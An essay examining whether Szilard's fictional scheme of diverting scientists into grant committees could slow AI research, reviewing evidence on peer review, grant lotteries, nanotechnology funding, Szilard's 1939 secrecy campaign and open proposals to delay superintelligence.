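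The best evidence on what grants produce comes from Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-Sector Patenting*. Money tends to go where discoveries already look likely, so comparing well-funded fields with poorly funded ones would mislead. They instead used a quirk in the NIH's rules. Most NIH institutes are devoted to particular diseases, and applications with similar scores can win or lose depending on which institute handles them, so some areas get extra money more or less by accident. Each additional $10 million led to two to three more patents by private companies. Carnehl and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that research grants lay the groundwork for later inventions. The paper measures the effect of adding money to an existing system, rather than of having the system at all, but adding money is what Gable proposes.

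Committees also seem to have some skill. *Big names or big ideas* (Li and Agha, 2015) examined more than 130,000 NIH grants awarded between 1980 and 2008. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15 per cent fewer citations and 14 per cent fewer patents, after adjusting for the applicant's record and institution. Fang and colleagues later reanalysed 102,740 of these grants, keeping only the applications with the best scores. Düzgüneş cites their analysis as proof that scores are nearly useless. Both results can be true if reviewers can tell a good proposal from a weak one but cannot rank the good ones. Both analyses leave out rejected applications, because projects that were never funded have no papers to count.

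Li and Agha's result helps answer whether a committee chooses better than chance, and the patent study helps answer whether the money does any good. Neither rules out a better way to spend the same money. Schweiger and colleagues describe a comparison of 17 countries, where those that relied more on competitive funding tended to gain fewer highly cited papers for a given increase in spending. The correlation was only 0.3, and countries differ in too many other ways for it to be strong evidence.

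### Lotteries and other alternatives

If reviewers can't rank the good proposals, a funder might as well draw lots among them. Wang describes an Australian analysis by Graves and colleagues, which found that 59 per cent of 620 successful applications would sometimes have failed with different reviewers. In 2009, stimulus money let the NIH's heart institute fund 165 grants that had missed its usual cut-off. They earned about as many citations per dollar as 458 grants that had met it.

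By early 2025 about a dozen funders had tried lotteries, usually after reviewers had removed the weak proposals. The Health Research Council of New Zealand began using one in 2013 to award grants of NZ$150,000 for unconventional projects. The Volkswagen Foundation in Germany followed in 2017. Bendiscioli reports that its scheme attracted about 500 applications a year for 30 to 50 grants, and that during the trial the foundation chose some of the middling proposals by peer review and others by lot, without telling the winners which method it had used.

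A lottery spares reviewers arguments over borderline cases, but it does little to reduce the preference for fashionable research if a panel still decides who may enter the draw. It can also attract weaker applicants. Carnehl and colleagues explain a model by Adda and Ottaviani in which researchers weigh the effort of applying against their chance of success, so weaker applicants have more reason to apply when the decision depends more on luck. A lottery meant to save reviewers time could therefore increase the number of applications they have to read.

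Some funders have tried to protect unusual ideas by giving each reviewer a "golden ticket", a single vote that can save a proposal the rest of the panel would reject. Villum Fonden, a Danish foundation, has done this since 2017. Wang tested the reasoning behind it on 10,625 papers that a leading machine-learning conference had rejected between 2017 and 2024. Wang asked which selection rule would have picked the rejected papers that later did best if the conference had accepted 10 per cent more papers each year.

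The runners-up, chosen for having the highest average scores, later ranked an average of 7.75 percentile points higher for citations than papers chosen because one reviewer was unusually keen (95 per cent interval 4.35 to 11.09). Papers chosen for their one keen reviewer did about as well as papers chosen by lottery.

This is a reason not to assume that a dissenting reviewer has seen something the others missed. But the reviewers were judging finished papers rather than research plans, and none of them had a ticket to use. A reviewer with only one ticket might use it more carefully than they would give a high score. Wang could also trace later citations for only about 70 per cent of the rejected papers. The more serious problem with using this test to assess Szilard's argument is that citations partly measure fashion, so a strange paper that opens a new subject ten years later would look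 like a failure.

Other proposals would change more than the last few places. Bornmann and Schweiger (2025), in *Reforming research funding*, suggest that journals review a study's plan before the study begins and that funders then pay for the plans that journals accept, so that reviewers judge the same work only once. Düzgüneş wants the NIH to give 80,000 scientists ten years of steady funding each, based on a one-page outline and a formula that uses measures such as publications and citations. That would free many reviewers, but it would also bring back the scores that Lawrence blamed for making scientists follow fashion. Unlike most critics of peer review, Düzgüneş proposes a test, in which the new system would run beside the old one for five to ten years and the results would be compared.

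The National Science Foundation may soon provide some evidence, since its 2027 budget request includes trials of golden tickets. Wang recommends comparing golden tickets with simply funding the runners-up. Judging such a trial by early citations alone would favor whichever method chose the most fashionable projects.

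## Could the same method slow AI?

In January 2023, Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology at Roots of Progress, shared the story's passage about the foundation "without comment". He posted it on the Progress Forum, whose members mostly want technology to advance faster, and on LessWrong, where many people fear that advanced AI could kill everyone. Someone on LessWrong replied that anyone who really wanted to slow AI should create a federal AI initiative and give it billions of dollars.

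Very little has been written on this idea since, and most of it is at least half a joke. The Progress Forum copy drew one comment. On Hacker News, a forum for programmers, people argued about grants and venture capital and hardly mentioned slowing AI. *Introducing WAIT to Save Humanity*, a spoof, is the closest to a full plan. WAIT stands for Wasting AI researchers' Time, and the設 plan is to divert researchers to "mundane and time-consuming activities". The spoof estimates the benefit at 2.2 million times that of the best global health programmes, with a range from minus 5 to 180 billion.

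Congress had passed the National AI Initiative Act two years before the LessWrong joke appeared, and the Federation of American Scientists has since backed a bill that builds on it. In 2024 a group of senators led by Chuck Schumer called for $32 billion for AI, a proposal that *The Schumer Report on AI (RTFB)* mocks as a list of wishes without a budget. The Trump administration's Genesis Mission, according to Scientific American, will pool federal data and computing power from 17 national laboratories. All of these were meant to speed up research. AI has advanced very quickly in the meantime, but that doesn't show what effect the programmes had.

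### The best case for the scheme

A ban antagonizes the people it restricts, and its supporters have to convince a legislature that AI is dangerous. A foundation like the one in Szilard's story could operate without a new law and without convincing anyone of the danger. Researchers would join it voluntarily, and politicians who would oppose a ban would be glad to open the new institute.

The money could also tie the field to its current approach. Nearly all of today's leading models are transformers, a neural-network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. One person on LessWrong suggested that if human-level AI needs something radically different, a large programme could spend everything on transformers and their uses, leaving no money to look for a replacement. The evidence that reviewers mark down very novel proposals makes this a little more believable. Another person thought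 the money would mainly produce more graduate students and professors, who would write so many mediocre papers that the good ones would be hard to find and reviewers would be worn out. But machine-learning conferences already receive more papers than they can review carefully, and the field has not noticeably slowed.

### Nanotechnology as a precedent

One reply to the LessWrong joke drew on the work of J. Storrs Hall, an American computer scientist who has written two books about nanotechnology. In *Nanofuture*, Hall repeats an old saying that a government serious about literacy and addiction would set up a Department of Drugs and declare a War on Education. In *Where Is My Flying Car?*, he argues that government efforts to promote nanotechnology backfired in a similar way.

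Hall uses "nanotechnology" to mean building complex systems from individually placed atoms or small molecules. Works in Progress' *Nanotechnology's spring* explains that this would give materials almost magical properties. In 2000 President Clinton announced a National Nanotechnology Initiative. Hall says the money attracted established scientists who relabelled their existing work, then found it easier to discredit the more ambitious kind of nanotechnology than to compete with it. His account goes further than that of Szilard's narrator, whose scientists follow the fashion but don't attack anyone who declines to.

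Another person in the thread objected that work on Hall's kind of nanotechnology died out worldwide, so American funding could not explain it. Hall might answer that dozens of governments copied the American programme within a few years, and that scientific fashions spread easily between countries. But he would need an example of a country where the work was going well until the grants arrived.

There are simpler explanations for nanotechnology's slow progress. The discussion *Why won't nanotech kill us all?* describes an attempt to place two carbon atoms on a carbon surface, which failed because the team could not reliably see the surface of diamond. A British research council paid for the attempt, so at least one committee was willing to back the ambitious version of nanotechnology. *Drexler's Nanotech Forecast* blames the state for doing too little. Eric Drexler, who popularized the idea,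 assumed that some government could still run a project like Manhattan or Apollo, but the United States may have lost that ability around 1969.

Hall proposes a plausible mechanism but supports it with only one disputed case. Even if he is right, the field he describes had almost nothing to sell and depended on public funding, so it is a poor guide to AI.

### Who needs a grant?

Szilard's narrator expects to steer "scientific workers in need of funds". The people building the most capable AI systems work for companies and don't apply for grants. The OpenAI Foundation, a charity that holds a large stake in OpenAI, is worth more than $100 billion, according to *AI 161 Part 2*. That would cover Gable's budget of thirty million dollars a year for more than three thousand years. If Szilard meant 1948 dollars, the budget would be roughly $400 million a year today, and the money would last about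 250 years. A grant programme would have to be enormous to influence companies of that size.

The scheme might still work indirectly, because universities train the people whom the companies hire. If grants kept the best graduates in academic jobs, the companies would have fewer recruits. But it would be difficult to match the companies' pay. The narrator offers his committee chairmen $50,000, perhaps $700,000 in today's money, and a leading AI researcher can earn many times that.

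Several people on Hacker News thought the narrator's speech also described venture capital rather well, since investors crowd into whatever is popular and engineers learn to pitch it. But investors lose their money if the popular idea fails, while a grant committee can keep funding a dead end for much longer if researchers keep publishing papers on it.

### New ideas or more scale

Companies have improved their AI models largely by making them bigger and training them with more data and computing power. If doing more of this is enough to reach superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything, then a foundation that kept everyone working on transformers would bring superintelligence sooner. Keeping researchers on a fashionable approach slows a field only if that approach will eventually stop producing progress.

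The current approach to AI might stop producing progress. In that case the scheme would delay academics who could have found the next approach, but would do little to stop a company from finding it. One person on LessWrong thought the plan might have worked before GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, but that by 2023 it was too late.

The timing would also be wrong for anyone who fears that AI will become dangerous within a few years. The method raises output for a few years before the drought, which the narrator can accept because he plans to sleep for two centuries. People worried about AI would get faster progress exactly when they wanted less, and the drought would be no use to them if someone had already built superintelligence.

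### Are scientists still the scarce input?

Slowing a field by moving its best researchers onto committees works only if a few exceptional people do much of the important work. This may still be true of AI, where companies compete fiercely for a small number of researchers, but that could change.

AI companies already use their own models to write code and help run experiments. If the models also become good at choosing which experiments to run, a company that lost its best people to a committee could use them to do part of those people's work.

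Deciding which problem deserves the next five years is harder than choosing the next experiment, so losing the best scientists to committees might still hurt research. A foundation could also put an AI model on a committee, but other copies of the model would stay in the laboratory.

As AI does more of the research, computing power becomes scarcer than researchers. Someone trying to slow AI would therefore do better to keep chips out of the laboratories than to draw scientists away, but this would take far more than the thirty million dollars in Szilard's story.

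### Safety research might slow first

Universities and charities that depend on grants do much of the safety research, while most capabilities research happens in companies that don't need grants. A scheme that affects only people who need grants would therefore probably slow safety research more than the capabilities research it was meant to slow.

Suppose the scheme cuts the speed of capabilities research to a fraction *c* of what it would have been, and the speed of safety research to a fraction *f*. By the time AI reaches any given level of ability, researchers will have done *f*/*c* as much safety work as they would have without the scheme. Delay helps only if *f* is larger than *c*. If capabilities research slows by 1 per cent and safety research by 10 per cent, *f*/*c* is 0.90/0.99, so researchers will have done about 9 per cent less safety work by the time AI reaches the same level.

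This assumes that safety research accumulates at its own pace. Some of that research requires studying powerful models, and would have to wait for them. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* still argues that time matters, because at each stage people must learn enough to make the next generation of AI safe before they build it. Human safety researchers are "too scarce and slow", so the essay calls for AI to do much of the work, but even then the time available matters.

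The scheme might also speed research up, because a new foundation would bring new money, and money usually produces research even when committees hand it out badly. If most of the successful applicants worked on safety, the scheme could raise *f* above 1. Gable would then have helped by accident, by funding useful research as ordinary grant programmes do.

There would still be a risk that researchers follow fashion. The OpenAI Foundation has promised to spend at least $1 billion in a year on problems such as new biological threats and economic upheaval. *AI 161 Part 2* criticizes this as a small sum compared with the foundation's total assets, but it is more than thirty times Gable's budget, and researchers who hope for a share have a reason to avoid subjects that would embarrass OpenAI.

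### Misleading the people it funds

Gable's applicants would believe the foundation existed to help them. Some would spend years on safe problems they might otherwise have dropped, and the committee members would give up their own research for a cause they would have rejected if they had known about it. A real foundation like this would waste people's careers without their consent.

Someone who expects AI to kill everyone could justify a few thousand disappointing careers only if the scheme worked, and there is little reason to think it would. The scheme would also probably be exposed, since the plan has been in print since 1961. Every honest funder of safety research would then come under suspicion, which would hurt people who warn about AI, because they depend on being believed. Secrecy would also prevent outsiders from debating how much to slow AI research and when to stop slowing it.

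Scientists can also be diverted openly. *Convincing All Capability Researchers* proposes paying the thousand best AI researchers to work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. They are all expected to fail, and the hope is that failing will convince them of the danger. At a million dollars each, the figure it mentions, this would cost a billion dollars. The plan would take the most active scientists out of the laboratory, much as Szilard's narrator wanted, but they would be told what the money is for.

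### Szilard's own attempt

Szilard had tried to hold back science himself, and he went about it by asking. He had patented the chain reaction in 1934. Grace, in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, put the obvious question to Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy: doesn't a patent usually make an invention more public? British law allowed the armed services to keep a patent secret if the inventor assigned it to them, and Szilard did so. (AI Impacts names the War Office as the recipient and Physics World's *Leo Szilard* names the Admiralty. The War Office turned it down, and the Admiralty took it in 1936.)

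News that uranium nuclei could split reached New York in January 1939. A chain reaction would be possible if each split released spare neutrons. On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, who was likely to look for these neutrons, warning that the result might lead to bombs and that physicists in America were thinking of not publishing such work. He also pressed Enrico Fermi to withhold results. Fermi thought a bomb unlikely and disliked secrecy, but eventually went along. When both men found the neutrons in March, they sent their papers to the *Physical Review* and asked the journal to hold them.

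Joliot and his colleagues Hans von Halban and Lew Kowarski published their own evidence on 18 March. Szilard's friends then cabled Paris a definite proposal to delay further papers, and leading British physicists were willing to join. Joliot's group answered that the idea was reasonable but too late, because American newspapers already had news of related work in Washington. They also wanted to publish first, and Szilard had never sent the cable his February letter promised. The New York papers were published, and on 22 April *Nature* carried the French estimate of how many neutrons each fission released. Two days later the chemists Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the German war ministry about a new kind of explosive.

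Secrecy worked better in 1940, after the war had begun. Szilard held back his own paper on a chain reaction in uranium and graphite, and persuaded Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that graphite absorbed very few neutrons. Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton, agreed to withhold his suggestion that uranium could be turned into another explosive element, now called plutonium. That summer the physicist Gregory Breit organised a committee to which American journals sent papers on fission before printing them. German scientists later measured impure graphite, got a discouraging result and relied on heavy water instead, although historians disagree about how much difference that made.

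MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduces a report by Katja Grace, an AI researcher, on whether Szilard's example held lessons for AI. Grace concluded that he probably slowed the German project, but that this may not have mattered much because the Germans fell far behind for other reasons. Ord (2022) advises treating the history of the bomb as an account of a similar case, which can inform thinking about AI but is not an exact guide to it.

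The campaign has little in common with the Gable scheme. Breit's committee did have scientists judging other scientists' papers, but everyone involved knew why. Szilard also wanted to slow only the Germans, and in the same months he was trying to raise money for the American work.

### Slowing AI in the open

Two weeks before Crawford shared the story, Grace (2022) asked in *Let's think about slowing down AI* why people who feared AI so rarely considered slowing it down. They were willing to try the enormous task of making a superintelligence safe, but dismissed slowing AI as too ambitious.

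Grace's main argument is that societies hold back valuable technologies all the time. American regulators barred human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease was killing about half a million people a year. Hardly anyone anywhere pursues human cloning. Useful technologies can also be delayed without deliberate restraint. Eleven years passed between Alexander Fleming's observation of penicillin and a serious attempt to make it into a drug. Grace thinks economic pressure is weaker than people suppose.

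A common objection to slowing AI is that restraint would hold back careful developers and let reckless ones win. Grace replies that coordination doesn't require a world government, and that people avoid many things because they see no benefit in them. If superintelligence would destroy its makers, they have no more reason to build it than to eat sand. This argument can only restrain developers who believe superintelligence would destroy them, and many now expect it to make them rich.

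Of the methods Grace lists, moving money and researchers from dangerous work to other projects is the closest to the Gable scheme. Another is a journal that would check results, record who found them first, withhold the details and pay scientists to take part. Grace compares this to what Szilard's circle arranged, but doesn't know whether anyone was paid then. Both methods use money to slow work down, but the people who take it know what they are agreeing to. Grace also assumes that AI would slow if its funding fell, whereas the joke about a federal initiative assumes that more funding would slow it.

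Open proposals have since become more common. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* suggests that researchers pledge to stop capabilities work for some months if enough of their peers at the leading companies do the same. That would solve the problem Szilard had with Joliot, who had no reason to wait if others were going to publish. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The group thinks people cannot prevent superintelligence but can delay it long enough for the world to prepare. Both proposals are open about their purpose, which the Gable scheme could not be. The pledge would also reach researchers at companies that have never needed a grant.
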